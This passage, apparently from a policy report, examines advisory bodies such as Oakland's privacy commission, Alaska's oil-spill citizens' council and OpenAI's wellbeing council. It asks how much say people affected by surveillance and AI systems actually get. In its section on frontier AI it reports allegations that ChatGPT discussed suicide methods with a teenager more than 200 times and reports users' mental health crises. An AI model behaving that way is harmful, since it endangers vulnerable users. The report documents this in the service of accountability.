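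Hotline staff seem to have had more influence than anyone at the meetings, because they could depart from the algorithm's score. An independent study found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often reports went forward for investigation, and that staff reduced it to 9% by using their own judgement. Families had no such discretion, and because the meetings were voluntary, they had no rule to cite if the county left them out.

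### Detroit's hearings and the 2021 ordinance

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition software in 2017 without public input or a council vote. They used the software with Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups had argued against it at several council hearings.

On 29 September 2020, the council voted to renew the contract. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told members that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. James Tate, a councillor who voted for renewal, said victims of crime wanted any tool that might bring justice.

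Tate had a point, since crime victims also live with the consequences of the decision. But he could have weighed their interests and still answered Petty's claim about bias. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, no council member answered it. The study treats this as an example of official procedures filtering out dissent. A simpler explanation is that the council had no duty to reply and a majority wanted the software.

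In 2021 Detroit passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police start using new surveillance technology. The original contract could not have gone through unnoticed under this rule. The ordinance has an exception for "exigent" (urgent) circumstances. Petty objected that the police would define these themselves, that the council would approve them in closed session and that repeated extensions could cancel out the policy. The exception is a weakness in the text, but the study gives no example of the police using it this way.

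Oakland's ordinance has a similar exception with tighter limits. An emergency must involve a danger of death or serious injury, or the imminent loss of evidence about such a danger. When the emergency ends, the police must stop using the technology, return it, normally within seven days, and report to the commission at its next meeting. However, the exception also covers events that attract at least 10,000 people and could draw national media attention, which might include a large protest.

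### How Oakland got its commission

Oakland's commission grew out of a campaign in 2013 and 2014 against the Domain Awareness Center, a project to extend a city surveillance network from the port and airport to the streets. It would have combined licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors, facial recognition and more than 700 cameras, including some at schools and public housing. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) recounts how residents, activists and the American Civil Liberties Union fought the plan until the council confined it to the port and airport. According to CityLab (2019), emails had showed that the project's real purpose was to spy on protesters.

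A temporary citizens' committee wrote privacy rules for the centre and suggested a permanent body because the technology would keep changing. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Establishing the Privacy Advisory Commission* (2015) took effect in January 2016 and created a commission of nine unpaid members. The mayor appoints them with the council's approval, and at least six must live in Oakland.

The ordinance lists the kinds of people who should sit on the commission: a privacy lawyer or activist, a current or former law enforcement officer who has worked with surveillance equipment, an auditor, a computer security professional and someone with experience of open government. It reserves no seat for anyone the police have wrongly stopped or investigated. The commission gets staff help at the city administrator's discretion.

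### What the council has to do

A second ordinance, passed in 2018 and amended in 2021, gave the commission its place in decisions. Under Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021), the procedure for a new technology is as follows:

1. City staff tell the commission's chair before they seek funding or proposals.
2. Staff write an impact report, which covers costs, possible bias, alternatives and other cities' experience. They also write a use policy, which sets out who can see the data, how long the city keeps it and who else can have it.
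3. The commission recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the policy. If it takes more than 90 days, staff can go to the council without its advice.
4. The council considers the recommendation at a public meeting. It may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties, and that no option with a lower cost or less impact on rights would work as well.
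5. Staff report every year on how they have used the technology. The commission can recommend that the city continue, change the policy or stop, and the council must then reconsider its finding. If the council withdraws the finding, the city has to stop using the technology.

Besides making consultation a precondition, this requires the council to reach a conclusion about costs and benefits. The annual reports also give the commission a regular chance to reopen a decision about a system already in use, which Detroit's residents did not have when they opposed the contract renewal.

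However, the council does not have to answer the commission's arguments. Oakland had considered something closer to a duty to reply. According to a 2015 city staff report, any change to the Domain Awareness Center would require at least 30 days of public comment and a written response from the agency. The later ordinance has no equivalent requirement for other technologies.

Anyone can sue to enforce the ordinance or a use policy. A person the city surveils in violation of either can recover $1,000 or $100 per day of the violation, whichever is greater, and the city pays the legal fees of plaintiffs who win. Families in Allegheny County could not have sued over a meeting, because the county had no legal duty to hold one.

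### Rules that the commission changed

The commission's early record was strong. At its second meeting, in 2016, a deputy police chief first described publicly how Oakland's police used cell-site simulators, which imitate phone masts to locate nearby phones. The department had used them since 2006. The commission drafted a policy requiring a warrant and yearly reports, and the council adopted it.

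After the police assisted in a federal immigration raid in West Oakland in 2017, the commission investigated and found a little-known agreement with the immigration agency, which the council later ended. In 2019 Oakland became the third US city to ban facial recognition, and the 2021 amendments extended the ban to other remote biometric tools and to predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. The 2019 ban was easier for the council to accept than removing equipment the police relied on, because nobody was proposing to introduce facial recognition at the time.

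### The fight over withheld records

Licence-plate readers were a harder test. In 2021 the police had 35 of them on patrol cars. They scanned passing plates, alerted officers to stolen or wanted cars, and stored the scans so investigators could later trace a car's movements. The commission's chair, Brian Hofer, had been asking since 2019 for audits and for records of who could see the data. The police told him to file a public records request like anyone else, and then did not fully answer it.

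In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. A council committee instead ordered the police to hand over the documents. The police produced reports for 2019 and 2020 but admitted that nobody had carried out audits for the three years before that. They also acknowledged keeping scans for two years, although their own policy set a six-month limit. Hofer said the new reports showed the FBI had more access to scans than the policy allowed.

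The council had rejected the commission's main recommendation, but its order produced evidence that the police had broken their own rules. Residents in Allegheny County had no body that could request such records every year.

Hofer sued the city that September through Secure Justice, a non-profit he ran. *Petition for Writ* (2021), his court filing, accused the city of violating the surveillance ordinance and public records law. He was not suing for the commission, which had no lawyer. The right to sue was valuable here partly because Hofer, the chair, happened to lead an organisation that could use it.

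The dispute also wore out the volunteers. When the city's chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, suggested a smaller group to work through the problem with the police, no member offered to join it. Two asked Hofer privately whether they should resign. DeVries was the closest they had to a dedicated employee, and he had other duties. He told The Oaklandside that departments had made mistakes while learning the process but were not trying to obstruct it. Hofer concluded that the model could not work without an inspector general, whose full-time staff could examine the data directly.

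### The licence-plate cameras of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Oakland had a far larger network, with about 290 fixed cameras from Flock Safety, a company that stores scans in a searchable online database. The police wanted a two-year, $2.25 million contract that would also add 40 cameras they could aim and zoom remotely and let private owners connect their own cameras to the system. The commission voted 4–2 against the proposal in October over privacy risks. A council committee split 2–2 in November, and another committee sent the plan to the full council anyway.

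On 16 December the council heard 145 speakers and approved the plan 7–1. Supporters, including immigrant business owners, argued that cameras mattered more because the city had 509 officers rather than the 877 a study had recommended. According to Local News Matters, the police credited plate readers with 98 arrests and the recovery of 32 vehicles and 29 guns since July 2024. They also pointed to a drop in homicides and carjackings, although crime can fall for many reasons.

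The council did add safeguards that two members proposed: tighter limits on sharing data outside California and five independent audits over the contract's two years. These addressed concerns that the commission had raised, but activists and the plaintiffs in a new lawsuit had raised them too, so the commission deserves only part of the credit.

Hofer, by then the commission's former chair, had filed that lawsuit in November, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025). He accused the police in the suit of sharing plate data with federal agencies, according to Briefly's *Oakland police hit with lawsuit for sharing license plate camera data*. The police said they had blocked agencies outside California from the Flock data since the cameras went up.

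The expansion had not happened by late August 2026 because city officials had not signed the contract. In the Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a local reporter who writes as the Oakland Observer says nobody seems to know why. He guesses that the existing cameras are running under an older agreement with the state highway patrol. One theory is that the city is waiting for the outcome of litigation. If so, a resident's right to sue has delayed the expansion for longer than the commission's vote did. The delay may also have postponed the five audits, which were tied to the contract.

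Residents know from the annual report that the cameras recorded about 638 million plates in 2025. That is more than six million scans for each of the 98 arrests, which cover a longer period. Amsterdam's welfare claimants made a similar argument about collecting data on many people to find a few. The police could answer that most scans have no consequences for the driver, that the same cars appear many times and that a single arrest may solve a murder. The ordinance at least requires the council to weigh these considerations.

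In June 2026 the commission sided with the police, voting 5–0 that the benefits of plate readers outweighed the costs and that civil rights were safe, according to the draft minutes in Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Members also backed a change that would let the police share plate data with the public works department and city attorney in illegal dumping cases, and asked for evidence next year that the sharing had helped.

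The June vote did not simply reverse the October vote, because it concerned the previous year's use of existing cameras rather than an expansion. By then, three of the seven members in November 2025 were also no longer on the roll. Only five members attended, the minimum for a valid vote, and they approved six annual reports that evening, four without discussion.

A month later, the commission's agenda included allegations that a regional intelligence centre had accessed Flock data in violation of state law. Residents were also writing to the council to oppose wider uses of the data, in comments collected by the City of Oakland. One, a parent of children in Oakland's public schools, asked the council to reconsider the whole contract. A favourable vote by five volunteers is therefore weak evidence that residents agree.

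Even a well-enforced use policy constrains the city more than the company that runs the database. The City of Berkeley (2026) describes how the supplier, Flock, reactivated a camera in Eugene, Oregon, after the police there had ordered it shut down, and the police learned of it from a member of the public. Oakland's ordinance voids contract terms that conflict with it, but someone still has to notice when a supplier ignores an instruction.

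### Is review too slow and costly?

Officials have a reasonable complaint about the workload. Each technology needs two documents, a commission review, a council decision and a report every year. Some of the required information also takes a lot of work to collect. In 2024 Oakland's police ran 204,750 searches on CrimeTracer, a database that combines police records from many agencies. The ordinance requires the police to report the race of everyone subject to a technology. In Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025), the police said this would mean checking tens of thousands of searches one by one, and asked for a waiver.

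The same report shows why review is worth some effort. The police had not audited CrimeTracer in 2024, and the system kept no statistics on which outside agencies had viewed Oakland's data. CrimeTracer blocked immigration agencies, but some agents at the FBI and other federal bodies had access. The report is dated May 2025 and was on the commission's agenda in November, so the public review came almost a year after the period the report covered.

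The city has made the process easier. Officials worried about the first year's workload, so the commission changed its draft ordinance and agreed to set priorities for the equipment it reviewed, according to the City of Oakland (2017). The 2021 amendments spared staff from returning repeatedly for technology that already had an approved policy. Police can also keep using equipment they had before the ordinance while it is under review.

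The Flock contract does not support the claim that the commission causes long delays. The council approved the plan about two months after the commission's vote, and the council's own committees took up much of that time. Officials then left the contract unsigned for at least eight months. The delay in the 2021 plate-reader dispute came largely from missing police records. Nobody has published how much staff time review takes, so that burden is harder to judge than the delay.

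### San Diego and Seattle

San Diego has a similar Privacy Advisory Board. In a public comment at the board's October 2025 meeting, a critic of the city's plate readers said the council had not followed the board's recommendations to reject some technologies, and the police had not met the board's conditions for others (City of San Diego, 2025). He made much the same complaint about the police in November (City of San Diego, 2026). These comments are one person's view, not a count of how often officials took the board's advice. The council did overrule the board in at least one important case, when it approved streetlights with cameras and plate readers in 2023 after the board had voted to reject them. The council also reduced the board's reach in 2024 with amendments that exempted more technologies from review.

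Seattle has put more money into the work than Oakland has. In 2021 its privacy programme had 18 staff, three of them working full time on the surveillance ordinance, while Oakland's volunteers shared one official with other departments. But Seattle's chief privacy officer still called the job "a slog". Her staff could get the paperwork done, but they worked for the city's technology department, so they were not the independent investigators Hofer wanted.

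Some cities have restricted the cameras more than Oakland has. Richmond and Santa Cruz shut theirs down in late 2025, and by October 2026 other Bay Area cities were tightening their rules or leaving Flock, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026). San Francisco's mayor and several other officials still defended the technology. A duty to consult can make a council look at the evidence, but whether the cameras stay depends on what its members and their voters want.

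### Experts and people harmed by mistakes

Hofer joined Oakland's commission in 2016 as a privacy advocate. In 2019, sheriff's deputies in a neighbouring county stopped him and his brother at gunpoint because a camera had wrongly identified their rental car as stolen. By chance, this gave the commission a chair who knew firsthand what a false alert could lead to.

His colleagues in 2021 included a manager at Facebook and a former chief technology officer of San Francisco. People with that background can spot a weak data-sharing rule in a long policy, which a driver with one bad experience might miss. The driver is better placed to explain how officers behave when the computer is wrong and how long it takes to clear up the mistake. A board could have both kinds of member if Oakland added one line to its list of preferred backgrounds.

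The annual reports are a poor substitute for such a member. They must summarise complaints from the community, and the police reported none about CrimeTracer in 2024. But people whom the police investigate after a database search may never learn about the search, so they would not know to complain.

Those who do find out have often had to go to court. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after facial recognition software produced a false match. Later that year the city council renewed the software contract over residents' objections. Williams sued, and under a 2024 settlement the police may no longer arrest someone based on a facial recognition match alone.

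## Why does advice from affected people so often change little, and what helps?

Detroit residents objected to facial recognition at council hearings, but the police changed their rules on it only after Robert Williams sued them. In most of the other cases too, advice corrected details of a system but rarely decided whether an organisation would use it. The same few causes recur, and the advisory bodies that coped best had some power that the organisation they advised could not easily take away.

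### Why advice fails

Officials often ask for advice after they have committed money or announced a date. The Dutch Parents' Committee sent its letter on a new claims route nine days after the government announced the route. But early consultation is not enough on its own. Amsterdam's welfare claimants objected more than a year before the live pilot, and the city still went ahead with it.

Advisers who cannot see how a system works have to guess, as couriers' representatives at Just Eat did when asked how the software set delivery times. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and put information on the bottom rung of their version of Arnstein's ladder. They argue that people must understand a system before they can properly consent to it, and must be free to refuse it before they can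 shape it. Oakland's experience supports putting information first. Its privacy commission could show that the police had broken their own rules on license plate readers only after the city council forced the police to hand over documents.

An organisation that controls an advisory body's money or seats can get rid of its critics without answering them. Twitter, for example, dissolved its Trust and Safety Council by email. However, advisers who depend on an organisation don't always hold back criticism. Amsterdam paid for the claimants' council that told it to abandon its model.

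Some consultations cover how to build a system but not whether to build it. Amsterdam treated advice to stop as a list of design improvements. Detroit's council, by contrast, voted on whether to renew its contract, so residents could ask it to refuse, but it renewed the contract anyway.

Officials who have no duty to reply can ignore an objection, as Allegheny County did with the complaint that its tool treated poverty as a danger to children. Requiring a reply is a modest remedy. The Dutch ministry had to reply, and parents still complained that they learned which advice it had rejected but not why.

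Finally, unpaid people wear out sooner than salaried officials. During the dispute over police records, two of Oakland's commissioners privately asked their chair whether they should resign. After years of organising against facial recognition in Detroit, Tawana Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted".

### What 80 research projects let people decide

Similar problems appear in computing research. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) analysed 80 papers (more than 80, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*) whose authors said they had used participatory methods to design an AI system, and found that most projects merely consulted people.

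| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Meet the researchers more than once | 18 |
| Influence the model itself, such as the data it used or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Help decide the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

The method partly explains the zero. The survey included only papers about designing an AI system, so a project whose participants talked the researchers out of using AI would probably not have qualified. It also covers only published research, where participation depends on the designers' goodwill, and leaves out works councils and commissions with legal rights.

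Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the researchers, who mostly wanted to give people more say. They blamed managers' targets, short grants, university semesters and the pressure to publish for the limits on this. One admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. That is probably true for the layout of a screen, but two hours can be worse than nothing if the organisation later cites them as evidence that people accepted a system they never had a chance to refuse.

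### Does the paperwork filter out refusal?

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, published in October 2026, Pandey and Saxena try to explain why consultation keeps failing even when well-meaning people run it. Agencies have to prove that they consulted, so they record what is easy to record, such as the number of meetings and comments sorted by theme. They choose the themes before anyone speaks. A request for clearer rules on data fits a theme, but "poverty is not neglect" or "do not build this" may not. Objections that don't fit are left out of the official account, and the agency can still truthfully report that it consulted the community. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", drawing on the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify society to administer it.

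Two researchers tested the idea on 22 documents about the systems in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances and minutes. For each document they asked who speaks, what words describe the public's input and the official decision, where the public's views appear, and which views are missing. They counted a view as missing only if another source showed that someone had expressed it. Both coded every document and settled disagreements by discussion.

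Allegheny County wrote that community engagement had been "a priority for the County", presenting consultation as something it had produced. Oakland's ordinance, by contrast, makes consultation a condition the city council has to meet.

The argument fits Allegheny County best. In Detroit, the public record includes both residents' opposition and the vote that overrode it. Amsterdam, which the study does not cover, publicly reported that claimants had advised it to stop. Officials in both cities proceeded despite the recorded opposition, so people lacked power over the decision more than they lacked a way to record their refusal. Pandey and Saxena would answer that Detroit's record reduced a charge of racial injustice to one preference among several. That may be true, but documents cannot show what officials privately considered, and a councillor who never mentioned bias could have thought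 hard about it.

The study has other limits, most of which Pandey and Saxena acknowledge. All three cases are American and had organised opponents. Deciding what is absent takes judgement, and they report no figure for how often the two coders agreed. They say they would be proved wrong by one public AI system over which a well-designed consultation gave the community real control without any outside legal authority, but they found no such case in the literature they reviewed.

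They use Oakland to identify four conditions that help: the law allows a refusal before any consultation starts, the reviewers sit outside the agency, the agency has to justify the system, and the review recurs every year. Oakland's commission does not fully meet these conditions, because only the elected council can refuse and the city controls the commission's seats and staffing.

### A citizens' council that the oil industry pays for

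For more than 35 years, a citizens' council in Alaska has had firmer independence than Oakland's commission. In 1987, a few residents of Cordova, a fishing town on Prince William Sound, were worried about oil spills. They asked Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which runs the Valdez oil terminal for the oil companies that own it, to form a citizens' advisory group. Alyeska declined. In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez left the terminal, hit a reef and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Alyeska's new president then invited local people to comment on its rewritten plan for dealing with spills. Three people from the resulting council told this history in a 1993 article. Steiner (1994) circulated the article to officials and oil executives in *Proposal to establish a nationwide network of Regional Citizen Advisory Councils*.

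The local group used the moment to bargain for complete independence, access to Alyeska's facilities, guaranteed yearly funding and a contract that would last as long as oil flowed through the pipeline. In February 1990 Alyeska agreed to all four, and the group became the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC). According to PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska*, the funding began at $2 million a year and now exceeds $4 million. Under the contract, Alyeska has no right to "any degree of control" over how the council forms or operates.

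Congress reinforced the deal six months later in the Oil Pollution Act. Under the statute, as printed in govinfo's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, the companies' spill plans stay approved only while the industry funds a citizens' council. A contract like Alyeska's meets this requirement if the government certifies each year that the council broadly represents local communities and interests. If Alyeska stopped paying, its contract would presumably no longer meet the requirement, and its spill plans could lose their approval. Uber's five-year deal with the Independent Drivers Guild had no such law behind it.

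The council's member organisations choose its directors and can replace them. In 1993 there were 18 of these organisations, including towns, Alaska Native communities, fishing and fish-farming groups, conservationists and tourism businesses. The oil industry and the state and federal governments appoint no directors. The directors are unpaid, but they have staff and can hire experts.

The council has little formal power beyond this. It can only advise, and the Act bars it from suing except over contracts. The Act also imposes a duty to reply to advice, with written reasons due within five days of a decision to reject it. That duty may not bind Alyeska, because the exception for the contract also covers this part of the law, but the contract has its own provisions on timely responses.

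Congress took the idea from Sullom Voe, an oil terminal in Scotland's Shetland Islands, but gave Alaska only the advisers, without the local power that backed them in Shetland. There, the elected local council ran the harbour and owned half of the association that managed the terminal, so oil companies had good reason to listen when its advisers raised a problem.

The two places also differed over secrecy. Shetland's advisory group met in private. Alyeska's officials wanted a similar arrangement in Alaska, so that the two sides could settle disagreements before the press heard about them. But members of Alaska's council feared that secrecy would make it look like "a lapdog rather than a watchdog", so they kept its meetings and reports mostly public.

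### What has the council changed?

The clearest successes came when the council had its own research and kept pressing for years. For its first two decades, the terminal released about 43,000 tons of vapour a year while loading tankers, including some 450 tons of benzene, which causes cancer. Alyeska studied the risk to Valdez residents. The council paid independent experts to check the company's methods, commissioned its own study and called for equipment to capture the vapour. In 1995 the federal environmental regulator agreed that Alyeska should have to install the equipment, which was working by 1998.

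The campaign to keep tug escorts shows the value of a body that outlasts a single decision. The 1990 Act required two tugs to accompany each loaded single-hulled tanker, so the rule would have lapsed as safer double-hulled ships replaced those tankers. The council began campaigning in 2006 to keep the escorts, and in 2010 Congress required them for all loaded tankers.

The council also found things that nobody else seems to have been checking. A study it sponsored in 2012 found that almost none of the terminal's buried or insulated pipes had been inspected for corrosion, inside or out, since construction in the late 1970s. By 2018, Alyeska had inspected the last major sections from the inside and found no damage that needed repair.

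Most of this comes from PWSRCAC's *Then and Now*, the council's own review. Regulators forced some of the largest improvements. Two weeks after the spill, before the council existed, Alaska's governor gave Alyeska 38 days to create a system that could handle another spill or risk a shutdown.

More than thirty years of well-funded oversight by the council did not by itself keep the terminal safe. In 2023, after current and former Alyeska employees came to it, the council published a report that found an "unacceptable safety risk" there and described pressure to cut budgets. But the employees could take their concerns to a body outside the company, and that body had the money to investigate.

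Alyeska also keeps some control over the council's funding. The company renegotiates the amount every three years, and a 2010 audit settlement requires the council's managers to check each year that the council is complying with the contract, according to PWSRCAC (2024). But Alyeska cannot end the funding by waiting for the contract to expire.

### AIDS activists on trial committees

People with AIDS won a stronger role in American medical research, where they could vote as well as advise. In the late 1980s, many drug trials excluded patients who were taking other medicines. Activists, many of them from the protest group ACT UP, taught themselves how trials worked and argued that the strict rules were cruel and produced poor data, because desperate patients hid other treatments or shared their pills. In 1990 they demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical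 research agency. Around that time they gained seats on the committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the publicly funded network that ran many of the studies.

The activists' expertise helped them, but the researchers also needed patients who would enrol and follow the rules. The workers at the Spanish train factory had similar leverage because management could not build trains without them. Welfare claimants lack this leverage because they need the money whether or not they trust the model.

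### The bodies compared

| Body | Who selects members | Who pays | Information | Duty to reply | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Participation Council (until 2024) | City executive, normally from the council's nominees | City | Presentations by staff | No, only to weigh advice | None |
| Dutch Parents' Committee | Minister | Ministry supplies the secretariat | Requests for advice, often late | Yes, with no deadline | None |
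| Postmasters on the Post Office board | Serving postmasters, from a screened shortlist | Post Office | Board papers, with gaps | No, but they can question managers | Two votes on a board of about ten |
| German works council | Employees | Employer | Employer's plans, plus expert help | Employer must negotiate over monitoring technology | Can delay new monitoring technology until a deal or ruling |
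| Ele.me's rider negotiators | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported | None reported | None |
| Uber drivers' appeal panel in New York | Guild recommends, Uber can object | Uber has funded the guild | Both sides' evidence in each case | Not needed, as the panel decides | Can reverse a deactivation but not a rule |
| Oakland's privacy commission | Mayor, with the city council's approval | City provides some staff help; members are unpaid | Impact and annual reports | No, but the city council must weigh costs and benefits | None; the city council can stop a system |
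| Alaska's citizens' council | Member organisations | Oil industry | Access to facilities, plus its own research | Under its contract | None |

Most of these bodies are paid for by the organisation they scrutinise, so that alone cannot explain why some achieve more than others. Eight bodies from such different fields are too few to establish which column matters most. Still, Alaska's council got results without any power to stop a tanker, which suggests that secure funding and independent research can partly make up for a lack of authority. Both worked best when a regulator or Congress was willing to act on the evidence.

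### Would a participation ledger help?

Mushkani's *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* proposes a "participation ledger", a database that links each contribution to the change it led to and to a test of that change. The ledger addresses the problems of lost advice, weak enforcement and unpaid work.

Suppose a rider tells the hypothetical delivery platform that its time limit ignores queues at popular restaurants. The ledger records her report, how she has agreed the company may use it and how the company will pay her. Engineers adjust the limit and attach a test, which might check that the software allows enough time for a set of past trips with long queues. The company reruns the test whenever it updates the software. If a later version fails, a representative the riders have authorised can issue a "capability voucher" to ask the company to pause that feature. The rider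 earns "participation credits" when her test catches a fault.

The repeated test is the best part of the idea, because an organisation can grant a request and then undo it in an unannounced update. The records would help too. Mushkani examined documents from four urban planning projects that took participation seriously. Only one stated its terms of payment, and none fully recorded which contributions led to which changes.

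The ledger is much weaker on enforcement. An organisation has to obey a voucher only if it has agreed to, perhaps in a purchasing contract, and organisations that ignore advice now have little reason to agree. Nobody has yet used the ledger in a working public service, and Mushkani has checked only that sample entries fit the format. Detailed records could also help an employer identify its critics, and credits could encourage people to submit trivial reports for the money. The proposal includes pseudonyms and limits on credits to reduce these risks.

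It also works poorly for refusal, when people advise against using a system at all. If Amsterdam had abandoned its model when the claimants asked, there would have been no later version to test and, apparently, no credits for them. Pandey and Saxena warn that detailed logs can filter out refusal just as thoroughly as crude ones. A ledger could reduce the problem by recording requests not to build a system, along with the organisation's reasons for going ahead. Paying members for their time, whatever they advise, would be simpler than credits.

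### Do members speak for anyone but themselves?

Officials who dislike a body's advice can always ask whom it represents. Alyeska's officials asked whether the citizens' council was expressing local opinion or its directors' personal agendas. The question can be an excuse, but it is often fair. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that the project team had started with the people it could easily contact and missed those it most wanted to benefit. In 74 of the 80 projects, the project leaders chose who took part. The AIDS activists who mastered trial design were largely white, well-educated gay men. Women and people of colour with AIDS had reason to worry that their needs would come second.

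How much it matters whether members are typical of the people affected depends on what the members are doing. If a claimant points out that only 3% of applications are fraudulent, officials can check the figure, so it makes no difference how typical she is. It matters more when members choose between higher pay and longer delivery times, because they may be giving up something their colleagues want. A body that can block or approve a system therefore needs a better mandate than one that only points out faults.

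Alaska's solution is to let the organisations that each director represents replace them. This works only while those organisations pay attention, and according to the 1993 article, interest was already fading as time passed after the spill. Elections give members a more direct mandate, but they suit a stable workforce better than couriers who leave within months. Filling some seats by lot from the affected group would stop the company from picking agreeable people for them and would reach those who never stand for election. The people drawn would need training, and they would need pay so that the seats didn't go only to those who could serve for free.

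A cheaper check is to survey the wider group on the main trade-offs and publish the results beside the body's advice. For instance, some Meituan riders asked their station manager to lift a limit on hours, and a survey could have shown how many riders wanted the limit.

One project in the survey by Delgado and colleagues had selected participants train models to make decisions in their place, because people could not vote a hundred times a day on where resources should go. This saves time on routine choices. But such a model can only extend the preferences people have already expressed, and the organisation would not learn from it that it was asking the wrong question.

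## What formal role do affected people have in governing frontier AI today?

The companies that build frontier AI have nothing like Alaska's citizens' council. They consult clinicians, researchers and samples of the public, but none appears to have given a permanent seat to people its models have harmed. Hollywood writers have a contractual right to discuss AI with the studios that use it. Bereaved families have had to rely on lawsuits and public testimony.

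The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died, according to an extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. These are only the cases reporters could find, so they do not show how common such crises are. Other people have found themselves in sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images that anyone can make with an image generator and a photograph. Writers and artists say that developers trained models on their work without permission, and that they now have to compete with those models for jobs.

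### OpenAI's Expert Council

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In October the company announced a council of eight researchers and clinicians to advise it on users' well-being.

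OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) promises regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. It adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The council can therefore advise OpenAI for as long as OpenAI wants it to. The announcement doesn't commit OpenAI to replying to the council's advice, giving members internal data or publishing their recommendations.

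OpenAI picked the members of its wellness council, who are experts in fields such as child development, psychology and computing. None specialised in suicide prevention (*OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included*), and OpenAI describes none of them as a harmed user or a bereaved relative. These experts probably know more than any one family about how common a problem is, but a parent who has read months of a child's conversations with a chatbot may know better how it responded as the child got worse.

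By June 2026 OpenAI listed only six council members. Sara Johansen, who had left the council, now heads the company's mental health product policy, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). Her move may bring the council's concerns closer to the people who make decisions. It could also lead other members to see the council as a route to a job, which would make it harder for them to criticise the company.

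### The advice on adult mode

OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the idea on X hours after the company introduced the council.

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed its council of wellbeing advisors on its plan for an erotic mode, and the council unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Members argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. One warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told them it intended to go ahead.

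The objection about minors was easy to check. OpenAI relied on software that estimates users' ages, and the software had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so roughly 12 million of them could have been given access.

OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March and put it on hold indefinitely later that month. The company said it first wanted long-term research into the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). That reason closely matches the council's concern about dependency, but others had also objected. Engineers had found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. Some staff thought the feature did not fit the company's mission, and some investors thought it would make too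 little profit to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

The Next Web suggests that the investors may have been decisive. This is plausible because OpenAI had known the council's view for weeks and kept going, much as Amsterdam did after its welfare claimants objected. Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

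### Advice on parental controls

OpenAI was more willing to follow the experts' advice on how to build a feature it already wanted. Individual council members helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that their teenager seemed to be in distress. OpenAI says their feedback made the messages more caring and respectful.

The alerts themselves have been less reliable. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a stricter mode for teenagers in August 2026. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but the parents' side received no alerts. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which campaigns for stronger protection of children online, but it also reported that ChatGPT still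 refused explicit sexual roleplay. Better wording doesn't help parents who receive no alerts, and the council has no stated power to make OpenAI fix the problem.

Outside the council, OpenAI consults a much larger group of clinicians. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut undesirable responses by 65–80%. By August 2026 the company was working with more than 260. OpenAI measured the reduction itself, but the result suggests that expert advice can change how a model behaves, as well as the text around it.

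Affected people may get a larger part in OpenAI's work with the American Psychological Association. The two organisations plan to bring together teenagers, families, clinicians and school psychologists to discuss how young people use AI. OpenAI says the work should draw on "lived experiences", but it has not said whether the same people will meet again or whether it will respond to them.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit foundation oversees safety across the company and can halt a model release. Its newest member is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He and the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, are well placed to judge technical risks, but the committee has no seat for someone who represents harmed users.

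### Do other companies have anything similar?

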